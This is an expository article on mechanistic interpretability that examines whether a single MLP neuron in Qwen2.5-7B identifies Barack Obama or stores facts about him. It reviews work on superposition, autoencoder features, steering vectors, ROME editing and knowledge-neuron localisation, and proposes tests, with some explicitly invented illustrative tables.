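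The scheme fails if several entities are active at the same position. Trump and Paris together give (1, 1, 2, 0), so neurons 1 and 2 sum to 2 and the reader wrongly detects Obama. Such overlap should be uncommon at the last token of a name, where the text usually refers to only one entity.

With combinations of this kind, a model can represent far more entities than if each had its own neuron. The 113,664 early neurons form about 6.5 billion pairs, more than enough for every entity in Wikidata, though interference would limit how many the model could use.

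A neuron shared by several entities can pass the causal tests in the earlier sections. Setting neuron 1 to zero disables the reader for Obama but not the one for Paris, so the damage looks specific to Obama if Paris is the control. It also disables the readers for Trump and Merkel, but the experimenter will only notice if they test one of them. If 100 million entities were each assigned a random pair of the early neurons, about 1,760 would share any given neuron, and a randomly chosen control would have a 1 in 57,000 chance of being among them.

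Injection has the same weakness. When neuron 1 is at its normal value of 1 and the others are at 0, no reader activates. Doubling neuron 1's value activates the readers for Obama, Trump and Merkel. If the model is then asked for the spouse of X, it might rank "Michelle", "Melania" and "Joachim" among its five most probable tokens, which counts as a success under Yona and colleagues' scoring. Injecting neuron 4 as the wrong neuron would not activate Obama's reader, so neuron 1 would pass that control too. An experimenter can detect this by checking which other people's answers became more likely.

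### What else activates the neuron

Since a few controls are unlikely to reveal sharing, the experimenter has to search for the entities that share the neuron. They can run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, record neuron 10941 at the end of every name, and list all the entities that bring it to at least half its usual value for Obama. Checking only the strongest examples could be misleading, because they might all be about Obama even if hundreds of other entities activate the neuron a little less.

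The experimenter should count entities as well as mentions. Suppose the neuron passes the threshold on 2,000 mentions, with 1,200 of Obama and 800 spread over 300 obscure people and places. Measured by mentions, the neuron is 60% specific to Obama, mainly because he is in the news so often, even though it responds to 301 different entities.

If most of these entities share a name or a category, the neuron probably detects that name or category. Superposition would instead produce a mixture of entities with no obvious theme, such as a Norwegian village and a brand of paint. The search should include strongly negative activations, because a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly positive for one entity and strongly negative for another.

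### How the effect grows with more neurons

An experimenter also needs to know how well the model can answer questions about Obama without the neuron. A probe trained on the layer's other 18,943 neurons won't show this. It will almost certainly detect Obama, because the residual stream carries his name into the layer whether or not neuron 10941 responds.

Arora and colleagues use two measures that can answer the question. Let $m(C)$ be the model's score on a task when only the neurons in a set $C$ keep their normal activations and all the others under study have their average values. Let $m(\emptyset)$ be the score when all of them have average values, and $m(M)$ the score of the unmodified model. Then

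$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the neurons in $C$ set to their averages and the others left unchanged. The ideal set has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough by itself, and a completeness of 0, because the other neurons can't replace it.

For Obama, the score could be the logit of "Michelle" minus the logit of "Melania" on a question about his wife. Suppose this score is 6 in the normal model and −2 when all the early neurons at his name are set to their average values. The table shows invented results for three sets of neurons.

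| Set | Score with only the set normal | Faithfulness | Score with only the set at average | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 10941 | 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Top 5 neurons | 4 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Top 50 neurons | 5.6 | 0.95 | −1.2 | 0.10 |

Neuron 10941 has a real effect, but it provides only a quarter of the signal, and the model does nearly as well without it. A set of five neurons would describe much better how the model identifies Obama. If the first row had been 0.9 and 0.1, the single neuron would have been the right unit.

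The choice of five or fifty neurons is arbitrary, so it is better to plot faithfulness across a range of sizes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, and reports the area under the curve. It also reports the area between the curve and 1, because a set can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. For an entity, the curve should start at a single neuron, and each relation should have its own curve.

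### Groups of neurons for relations

The most detailed results on how effects grow come from neurons for relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in two Llama 2 models. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation over a prompt distinguished that relation from the others. They then set the top 3,000 to zero and tested the model on 50 facts about entities not used in the ranking.

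Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to zero made little difference. The number of neurons needed varied a lot between relations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%, while removing 50,000 still left accuracy on people's occupations at about 20%. Liu and colleagues count the outputs of all three weight matrices in an MLP layer, so a SwiGLU neuron counts as two of their units.

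Liu and colleagues also tested whether the extra losses came from the extra neurons alone. Across the 12 relations, the model answered 103 prompts correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model got 25 of these prompts wrong. The other 78 failed only when both groups were missing, which suggests that either group could largely compensate for the loss of the other.

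Many neurons served more than one relation. Occupation and sporting position each had 3,000 neurons and shared 297 of them, whereas two random selections of that size from the model's 835,584 units would share about 11. Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved answers about another. In the smaller model, removing the neurons for 5 of the other 11 relations raised accuracy on questions about people's mothers.

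Liu and colleagues conclude that no single neuron fully encodes a fact. That conclusion fits their results but doesn't refute the claim about neuron 10941. A relation covers hundreds of facts about different entities, so it may need far more neurons than one person's identity does. The smallest group Liu and colleagues removed had ten neurons, and most relation neurons were in the middle layers.

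### Neurons against learned features

Researchers designed sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, but they disagree about whether the learned features are better units than neurons.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose the units and 40 to test them. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which is close to the number of features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured features for two reasons. They used the numbers in an MLP layer's output vector instead of the activations of its neurons, which made the necessary sets about 100 times larger. They also chose units with integrated gradients, and using RelP instead closed most of the remaining gap.

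Activations and outputs differ because an MLP layer applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to learn distinct functions during training. The output vector is a sum over all the neurons, and its individual entries are not singled out in this way.

*The Knowledge Microscope* reports the opposite result for facts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Removing the selected features from the residual stream after an MLP layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the selected neurons. Removing only the most active feature lowered it by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. The features were also easier to interpret. Another language model's predictions of their activations had an average correlation of about 0.6 with the real ones, four times the figure for neurons.

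The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Subject-verb agreement depends on a single distinction, singular or plural, which recurs in every sentence. Recalling facts requires the model to distinguish thousands of entities, so superposition should be a bigger problem for the neurons involved in recall. Arora and colleagues' result therefore gives little reason to expect that one neuron can identify one person.

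The comparison in *The Knowledge Microscope* is also uneven, because a residual-stream feature can contain information from every earlier layer, while a neuron contributes only its own output. Features learned from the MLP activations are a fairer match, and their effect was only about 10% smaller than that of residual-stream features, so where the features were taken from doesn't explain most of the gap. The way neurons were selected might explain it. The study located them with a version of integrated gradients, the method that also put neurons at a disadvantage in Arora and colleagues' tests.

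The removal method also differed between the two kinds of unit. To remove a feature, the experimenters replaced the whole activation vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction, minus that feature. Any error in the reconstruction could also lower the probability of the answer. One could control for this by inserting the reconstruction with no feature removed and subtracting any drop in probability it causes.

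Changing one feature is also not equivalent to changing one neuron because, as Ernst and colleagues point out, a feature that is sparse in the learned dictionary changes many neurons at once. In their experiments on attention heads, small sets of neurons steered models better than dense vectors did. When only a few neurons were changed, sets spread over several layers clearly did better than sets from one layer. A search for neurons that track Obama should therefore be able to combine neurons from different layers.

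Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than the plain dimensions of a hidden vector, which they call neurons. These dimensions are like the 3,584 entries of Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream, so the result is weak evidence about MLP neurons. Distributed alignment search did best. It fits directions so that exchanging the values along them between two runs changes the output as predicted. But the four tasks were name completion, arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one about colours and one about school science. None of them tests recall about a named person.

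### A comparison on equal terms

An experimenter choosing between neurons, features and directions to represent Obama has to test all three on the same questions, at the same position and with interventions of similar size. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, applies the cause and isolation scores from Huang and colleagues to learned features. It fits a mask that selects which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the same procedure could select neurons.

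The table gives invented scores for the exchange between Obama and Trump in a text that also mentions Merkel. The experimenter did not use the relations in the table for fitting.

| Exchanged between the two runs | Answers about Trump that become Obama's | Answers about Merkel that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Top neuron for each man | 45% | 98% |
| Top 5 neurons for each man | 62% | 97% |
| Top 50 neurons for each man | 74% | 81% |
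| One fitted direction | 71% | 97% |

Five neurons are better than one here because they have a larger effect and are almost as specific. Fifty have an even larger effect, but they also disturb answers about Merkel. The direction is the best of the four, so the experimenter should look at its weights. If neuron 10941 accounts for 90% of the sum of the squared weights, the direction is mostly that neuron, with a few corrections. If it accounts for 2%, the search found one visible part of a signal distributed across many neurons.

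The direction also had an advantage in fitting, because a direction in one layer's activations has 18,944 adjustable weights, whereas choosing one neuron from 530,432 takes about 19 yes-or-no decisions. Testing on new relations removes some of this advantage, and a scrambled control would also help. For this control, the experimenter fits another direction in the same way, but trains it so that the signal from Obama's name produces Merkel's answers. If that direction also works on new relations, the fitting procedure can create an effect unrelated to how the model normally identifies Obama.

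### Directions and features are not unique

A direction that passes these tests may be one of many that would. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why for steering vectors, which experimenters add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For small changes, the effect of adding a vector $v$ is approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

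$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

Suppose the output is twice the first activation and doesn't depend on the second. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) to the activations then raises the output by 2, so no test of the output can show which vector is the "real" one.

Whether such a $v_0$ exists depends on where the experimenter intervenes. It must exist in an MLP layer of Qwen2.5-7B, because the layer has far more activations than outputs. It might not exist in the residual stream, because $J$ has a row for each of 152,064 tokens and changes from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large models have many directions with almost no effect.

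They tested this on five traits, such as politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait, they derived one vector from the average difference between contrasting prompts and another from the direction in which activations varied most. The cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. Yet the scores from the two vectors never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation.

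This is suggestive, but two steering vectors that both have almost no effect would also produce similar scores. That may be a better explanation for a pair pointing in nearly opposite directions. Comparing each vector with no steering would distinguish the two cases.

More flexible searches have a more serious problem, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study methods that convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, exchange some of those coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some conversion will make any network appear to implement any algorithm that solves its task. This is possible because a network usually keeps different inputs distinguishable, so a complicated enough conversion can map each input to activations that produce the required output.

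They showed this in practice on a task like completing "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. With a non-linear conversion, the exchanges had the predicted effect 100% of the time in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Linear conversions came close to 100% only in a fully trained model. The result is therefore a reason to distrust flexible non-linear searches, but much less reason to distrust a search for a single direction. An experimenter can still repeat any search for Obama's direction on a copy of Qwen with random weights. If the search succeeds there, it is too flexible.

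Learned features also depend on how many the experimenter chooses to learn. *The Knowledge Microscope* compared autoencoders with between 9,216 and 73,728 features and found that features split into finer ones as the number grew. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for Obama, while a larger one has separate features for his presidency and his books. Neurons avoid this problem because their number and weights are fixed before the experiment, though that doesn't make them the units the model uses.

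### Famous and rare entities

Yona and colleagues chose well-known countries, cities and people first, then filled their list from the most popular entities in PopQA. They write that their clearest results are for popular entities, but they have no rare ones for comparison.

In the example with four neurons, giving Obama a private neuron would leave three for everyone else. Those three form only three pairs, so the layer could represent four entities instead of six. Even with this loss, training is more likely to give a private neuron to a name that occurs millions of times than to one that occurs fifty times, because mistakes about the frequent name add more to the total error.

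An entity's fame might also make a neuron's effect harder to see. Liu and colleagues counted how many documents in Dolma, a public collection of text, mention both parts of each fact. Facts that the models still recalled after 3,000 relation neurons were removed were generally more frequent than facts they no longer recalled. The difference was statistically significant in the 13-billion-parameter model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11), and Dolma is only a substitute for Llama 2's unpublished training data. If the pattern is real, the model may have more ways to recall frequent facts. It could then have a neuron specific to Obama and still recall facts about him without it.

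To test this, an experimenter could divide PopQA's entities into ten bands by how often their names occur in a public corpus, and take 100 from each band. They would keep only entities for which the model answers at least five of ten questions correctly, because a drop in recall can't be measured if the model recalls nothing to begin with. For each remaining entity, they would find the smallest set of neurons with a faithfulness of at least 0.8, and count how many other entities activate that set's top neuron.

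If private neurons exist only for famous entities, the typical set should grow from one neuron in the top band to perhaps dozens in the lower ones. The band where one neuron is no longer enough would show how far the entity-cell account extends. If one neuron seems to be enough even for obscure people, the counting argument implies that other entities probably share it, and the experimenter should look for other names that activate it. Rare names often consist of several common tokens, so many of these neurons may detect a surname or its last few letters.

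## Testing whether the knowledge is stored there

Suppose neuron 10941 passes every test so far. It responds only to Barack Obama, removing it damages recall about him, and later layers use its output. The facts about him could still be stored elsewhere in the model. Similarly, readers would have trouble looking up a person in a book whether someone had blacked out the name in the index, leaving the pages about that person intact, or torn out those pages.

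Yona and colleagues describe their neurons as access points and don't claim that the neurons store the facts. They changed only activations, not weights, partly to keep access to an entity separate from lasting edits to the model. Other researchers have claimed that MLP layers and small groups of neurons do store facts. The dispute over that claim shows what evidence would be needed to conclude that an entity neuron does too.

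### What changing activations leaves open

In one possible version of the Obama neuron (version A), the output vector $v$ is an arbitrary code for Obama, which MLP layers a little later turn into facts. In another (version B), $v$ is itself a sum of vectors for Michelle, Hawaii, the Democratic Party and so on, and attention heads copy whichever one answers the question. In both versions, setting the neuron to zero makes the model fail, and injecting its signal at a placeholder restores the answers.

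Tracing which components read the neuron's output gives better evidence, because only version A needs later MLP layers to supply the facts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because in version B those layers might still have to convert the facts into a form that attention heads can read. Holding the layers fixed would then block recall in both versions.

A single vector could hold many facts, so limited capacity doesn't rule out Version B. Suppose each fact has its own direction of length 1 in the 3,584-dimensional residual stream, that these directions are unrelated, and that $v$ is the sum of 20 of them. A head that reads one fact gets a signal of 1, plus interference from the other 19 of about $\sqrt{19}/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.07$. With 100 facts, the interference is only about 0.17.

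The claim that weights store facts has implications that ablation and injection don't test. If $v$ holds the facts, an experimenter should be able to delete one and keep the rest. Deleted facts should stay lost until someone retrains the model on them, and copying the weights into another suitable model should transfer the facts. Setting $v$ to zero in the weights only makes an ablation permanent, so it provides no further evidence.

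Successfully writing a new fact into the neuron also doesn't show that the model used what $v$ originally contained. Suppose an experimenter finds that shifting the residual stream by $\delta$ at the end of Obama's name makes the model name someone else as his wife. If the neuron's activation there is 5, adding $\delta/5$ to $v$ produces that shift. The edit would work even if no later layer had ever used the original $v$. As with negative scaling, it would hardly affect text about Trump, where the neuron is almost inactive, so it would look specific to Obama whatever $v$ contained beforehand.

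### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that MLP weights store facts. It starts with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model operates normally and answers "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the same noise but restore one internal state to its value from the normal run, then measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

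They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues also restored a state at the name while holding the later MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in a higher layer kept most of its effect. We would expect this if the early layers identify the subject and the middle MLP layers supply the facts. So the main evidence for storage in GPT-2 XL suggests that a neuron as early as number 10941 would provide access to the facts. Qwen may differ, since its factual recall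 seems to depend more on attention.

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a representation of the subject and puts out remembered properties of it. To test this, they edited the weights with a method they call Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats a layer's output matrix $W$, whose columns are the output vectors of all its neurons, as a memory that maps one pattern to another. Let $\mathbf{a}_*$ be the pattern of activations across the layer at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several texts. Let $\mathbf{m}_*$ be an output that makes the model answer "Paris", which they find by optimisation. The edited matrix is

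$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(\mathbf{m}_* - W\mathbf{a}_*)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{a}_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{a}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{a}_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $\mathbf{a}_*$ gives exactly $\mathbf{m}_*$, so the layer now produces the new output for the Space Needle. The matrix $C$ records how activations vary together over a sample of Wikipedia text, and using it keeps changes to the layer's outputs for other subjects small. On 10,000 questions, GPT-2 XL gave the target answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards.

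ROME adds a different multiple of one vector to each neuron's output vector. This changes many neurons at once, so its success is evidence about a whole layer. Meng and colleagues contrast their view with the idea that each neuron is a separate memory. ROME also has the same weakness as the edit about Obama's wife. The optimisation can produce any $\mathbf{m}_*$ that works, so success shows that a layer can hold the new fact, but doesn't imply that it held the old one.

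We know where an edit puts the new fact. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that we can identify the edited layer from the rank-one structure of the change, and the edited relation from the edited weights. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training leave no such evidence.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If editing succeeds because it overwrites the stored fact, it should succeed best in the layers where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts for which GPT-J gives the correct answer. For each fact and each of nine layers, they measured how far tracing at that layer restored the correct answer's probability. They then edited the same fact at the same layer with ROME and measured the rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability as a share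 of the largest possible increase.

At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and the rewrite score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Editing worked at almost every layer, which partly explains this result. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation in the score must therefore come from the gap between the last layer and the others, which is why the choice of layer explains so much of it. In the other layers, the average was already close to the maximum, so editing the layers that tracing identified could hardly do much better than editing others. But success at nearly every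 layer also means that a successful edit doesn't prove the fact was stored where the edit was made. A fact isn't equally stored in nearly every layer, so an edit must be able to override it from somewhere else.

Hase and colleagues also brought the editing task closer to tracing by trying to erase a fact, strengthen it, restore the output that the noise had caused, and force the correct answer when the name was noisy. Across four editing methods, adding the tracing result to the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in editing success. The erasure result is the most relevant to where a fact is stored, because deleting a fact seems to require knowing its location.

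Defenders of storage can reasonably reply that Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact, so successful edits in several of them are no surprise. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They also accept that tracing helps show where a model carries information, but conclude that the best place to edit is a different question. Their result doesn't refute the storage hypothesis, but it does mean that successful edits aren't evidence for it.

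Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem outside factual recall. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, they used probes to look for the attention heads responsible for truthful answers in Alpaca-7B, a model based on Llama, and selected 16 of its 1,024 heads. Steering these heads with a standard method improved the answers much more than steering random heads did ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like strong evidence that they had found the right heads.

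They then searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these edits, the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, but 16 random heads were often just as good. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference between selected and random heads came from the steering method, which used the same activation statistics that had been used to select the heads.

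The matching control for neuron 10941 is to optimise the same edit for other neurons that are as active as it is at Obama's name. If most of them can make the model name a different wife, the edit doesn't show that the original fact was in neuron 10941. Some of these neurons will also be active on other people's names, so their edits will be less specific, but that would only confirm that neuron 10941 is selective, which the experimenter already knew.

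### The same procedure applied to grammar

Another way to check a method for finding stored facts is to apply it to something that isn't a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had used to find knowledge neurons in BERT and applied it to the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows.

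The search identified a neuron in layer 10 for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another in layer 9 for every pairing with "these" or "those". By the usual measures, grammar was as localised as factual relations, and its neurons were in the same upper layers as those for factual relations.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely. Grammar doesn't explain this, because "scattered" can modify a noun that isn't plural, as in "scattered rioting", but the word usually occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together.

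Zeroing the neurons reversed only a small share of the model's choices between the correct and the incorrect form, at most 5.2%. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues found that the editing method ROME changes answers far more reliably, over 96% of the time, so they tested whether the new answers behave like knowledge. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it say people with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said people with tooth pain should see a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which affect which words follow which but don't amount to knowledge.

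The Rome example proves less than the toothache example. A telephone directory sorted by name holds people's numbers, even though it doesn't help you find whose number you have. A model could likewise store a fact in a way that lets it be retrieved in only one direction. The claim that an entity neuron stores knowledge requires the weights to hold associations that later layers can use, which is a weaker condition than knowledge in the philosophical sense.

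The toothache example is harder to answer, because a fact about dentists shouldn't depend on which of two synonyms appears in the question. The corresponding check for Obama is to edit his wife's name using prompts that contain "Barack Obama" and then ask who the wife of "the 44th president" is. If the answer changes only when the prompt contains "Barack Obama", the edit altered what the model outputs after a name.

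The grammar result shows that passing the knowledge-neuron procedure isn't enough to establish that a neuron stores a fact. It doesn't show that MLP neurons hold no facts, since they could hold both facts and patterns of grammar. Balogh goes further, arguing that ROME changes routing decisions and leaves stored facts alone, but his evidence is from the last layer of a small model, whereas ROME edits middle layers.

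### One fact, different neurons

If a few neurons store a fact, the same neurons should turn up however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization* by locating neurons separately for several wordings of each fact in GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their consistency score is the number of neurons found for at least two wordings divided by the number found for at least one.

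A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a threshold. Under all three localisation methods, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. These percentages depend on the threshold, but lowering it wouldn't make the assumption hold, because even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3-8B had average scores below 0.2.

All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so unstable attribution could explain some of the mismatch. Chen and colleagues therefore also erased facts by setting the located weights to zero. The table gives their results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B. The first three columns of scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

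| Weights set to zero | Erasure for the wording used | Erasure for other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Neurons found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Neurons with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing the neurons for one wording of a query barely affected the answers to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings did affect them, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and damaged unrelated answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that, for these facts, the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, an idea they call query localization. They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores lowered the activations of the neurons for the current wording but hardly changed those for other wordings. On their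 account, attention selects which neurons express the answer.

The last row of the table is encouraging for entity neurons. Chen and colleagues chose the neurons in that row for having attribution scores that were high on average and varied little across wordings. Yona and colleagues' stability score applies a similar criterion to activations. Using these neurons to erase a fact worked far better under other wordings than using neurons chosen for a single wording, and it did little general damage. Some of the mechanism behind a fact must therefore be shared by several wordings.

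Neuron 10941 could be in that common part. In "Barack Obama is married to" and "Barack Obama's wife is called", the model processes the name before it reads anything that differs, so the neuron has the same activation at the end of the name in both. Query localization therefore doesn't rule out that such a neuron stores facts, but an experimenter can't treat the neurons that help produce "Michelle" for one question as the place where the model stores that fact.

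### Facts planted in known weights

Nobody knows where a pretrained model stores its facts about Obama, so nobody can use those facts to check whether a localisation method finds the right place. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text.

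For each sentence, the researchers started with a fresh copy of the model, chose 1% of the MLP output vectors at random, and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. In the smallest model, this is about 370 of 36,864 vectors. They then used each localisation method to select the 1% of neurons in every layer most likely to be responsible for the memorisation. The table shows the percentage of the trained vectors that each method found.

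| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Pythia, 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (from network pruning) | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming (from network pruning) | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing neurons one at a time | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
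| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The pruning methods learn which neurons the model can do without while still producing the sentence. They did best, but found at most half the vectors. Integrated gradients, the usual method for finding knowledge neurons, found about 20% in the smallest model and just over 4% in GPT-2 XL. When Chang and colleagues trained only 0.1% of the vectors, integrated gradients found 53.5% in the smallest model but only 13.8% in GPT-2 XL.

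The weak result for contribution size is the most relevant to entity neurons, because that method multiplies a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. Training changed only the output vectors, while a neuron's activation depends on its input vectors and on what reaches it from earlier layers. A neuron can therefore gain new information in its output vector without becoming more active. Yona and colleagues searched for neurons that respond steadily to Obama's name, but for the same reason, such a response is almost no evidence of whether $v$ holds facts about him.

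The benchmark differs from ordinary training, which can change any weight and may put facts where they are easier or harder to find than in a random scatter of vectors. Chang and colleagues therefore added a second test with text the models had memorised in pretraining, such as poems and software licences. Removing the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete selected made the larger Pythia model forget 57.7% of the tokens in the target text. It also damaged the model's recall of other memorised texts, so the neurons weren't specific to the target text.

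They preferred removal to editing here because, as Hase's results suggest, setting neurons to zero gives the experimenter little freedom, so removal is less likely to succeed at the wrong location. They left out the lowest layer because removing neurons there damaged memorised text indiscriminately. Early neurons may affect recall of many texts without storing any of them.

Later studies that plant information in models have mostly tested ways to remove it. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* trains small models on artefacts such as noise and backdoors and compares methods for erasing them. Most earlier methods were either fast or effective, but not both, and a new one, Balanced Subnet, did best. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applies causal tracing to a two-layer model trained on synthetic facts. The first MLP layer scored higher than the second, and this result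 was used to choose which layer to edit. The facts had not been assigned to that layer beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether tracing was right.

### Four tests for an entity neuron

To show that neuron 10941 stores the knowledge, we need tests that a neuron would fail if it only gave access to knowledge stored elsewhere. The table lists four such tests. For each one, it gives the result that would support storage and the other explanations that this result would count against. If recall depends on a set of neurons, the same tests apply to the whole set.

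| Test | Result that supports storage | Readings it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove parts of the output vector | Many facts about Obama change, each with a different part; facts about others stay | Name detector, category detector, unread neuron |
| Delete the output vector and ask by another route | Facts stay lost under other names and descriptions | Name detector, access point |
| Retrain the damaged model on a few of the facts | Only the retrained facts return | Access point |
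| Copy the neuron's weights into a model that lacks the facts | The second model answers questions about him | Access point, familiarity signal |

In the first test, the experimenter should take something away from $v$ and add nothing, because an optimised addition can write in a fact that was never there. They can use other people to estimate a direction $u$, of length 1, that separates the residual streams of people whose wives are called Michelle from those of people whose wives aren't. They then remove the part of $v$ along it:

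$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

If $v$ holds the facts separately, the edit should stop the model from recalling Obama's wife but not his birthplace. If $v$ is an arbitrary code, the edit should do nothing or weaken all the answers together. In either case, recall of facts about Michelle Obama and other presidents should be unaffected, and a loss there would suggest that the neuron detects the surname or the office. The test doesn't fully rule out that $v$ only gives access to facts stored in later layers, because different later neurons might read different parts of the code. If holding the later MLP outputs at their normal values restores recall of the wife, those layers were probably supplying the fact.

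An experimenter can do part of the second test without editing the model. They ask it whom "the man who beat John McCain in 2008" married, and record neuron 10941 throughout the question. If the model answers "Michelle" while the neuron stays inactive, the fact must come from somewhere else. If the neuron is active, they set $v$ to zero and ask again, using descriptions, aliases and other languages. Any answer that is still correct shows that the neuron isn't the only store, although it could still hold one of several copies. Reversed questions such as "Who is Michelle Obama's husband?" are weaker evidence, because the model may have learned that direction separately.

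Retraining tests whether the missing facts were deleted or are just inaccessible. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions about Obama correctly, and 20% after an experimenter deletes the relevant output vectors. The experimenter then briefly trains the model on Obama's birthplace, party and university, and tests it on his wife, children and year of birth. If accuracy on these untrained facts rises to 80%, the training has reconnected his name to facts still stored in the model. If it stays near 20%, the deletion probably removed them.

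A model can guess some untrained facts from the trained ones, such as Obama's nationality and first language from the fact that he is an American politician. The experimenter should give the same training for an invented politician and subtract any gain on the untrained questions about him from the gain for Obama. They should also retrain another copy of the damaged model on facts about Trump, since any training might undo some general damage. If the untrained facts don't recover, a few training steps may have been too few to rebuild the connection, so the failure doesn't prove that the facts were stored in the damaged part. To check whether the training was long enough, the experimenter can cut off access to another entity's facts while leaving them intact, for instance by blocking attention to its name, and confirm that the same amount of training restores access.

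The most direct test is to transplant the neuron into another model. Both models have to come from one checkpoint, because the same direction in the residual streams of two independently trained models would mean different things. The experimenter makes two copies of the checkpoint and trains one on texts about fifty invented people. They find the neuron that best tracks one of these people, by the same search as for Obama, and copy its input and output vectors into the other model. If the neuron stores the facts, the second model should now output that person's birthplace. If it is only an access point, the second model should fail, because it has no facts about that person for the signal to retrieve.

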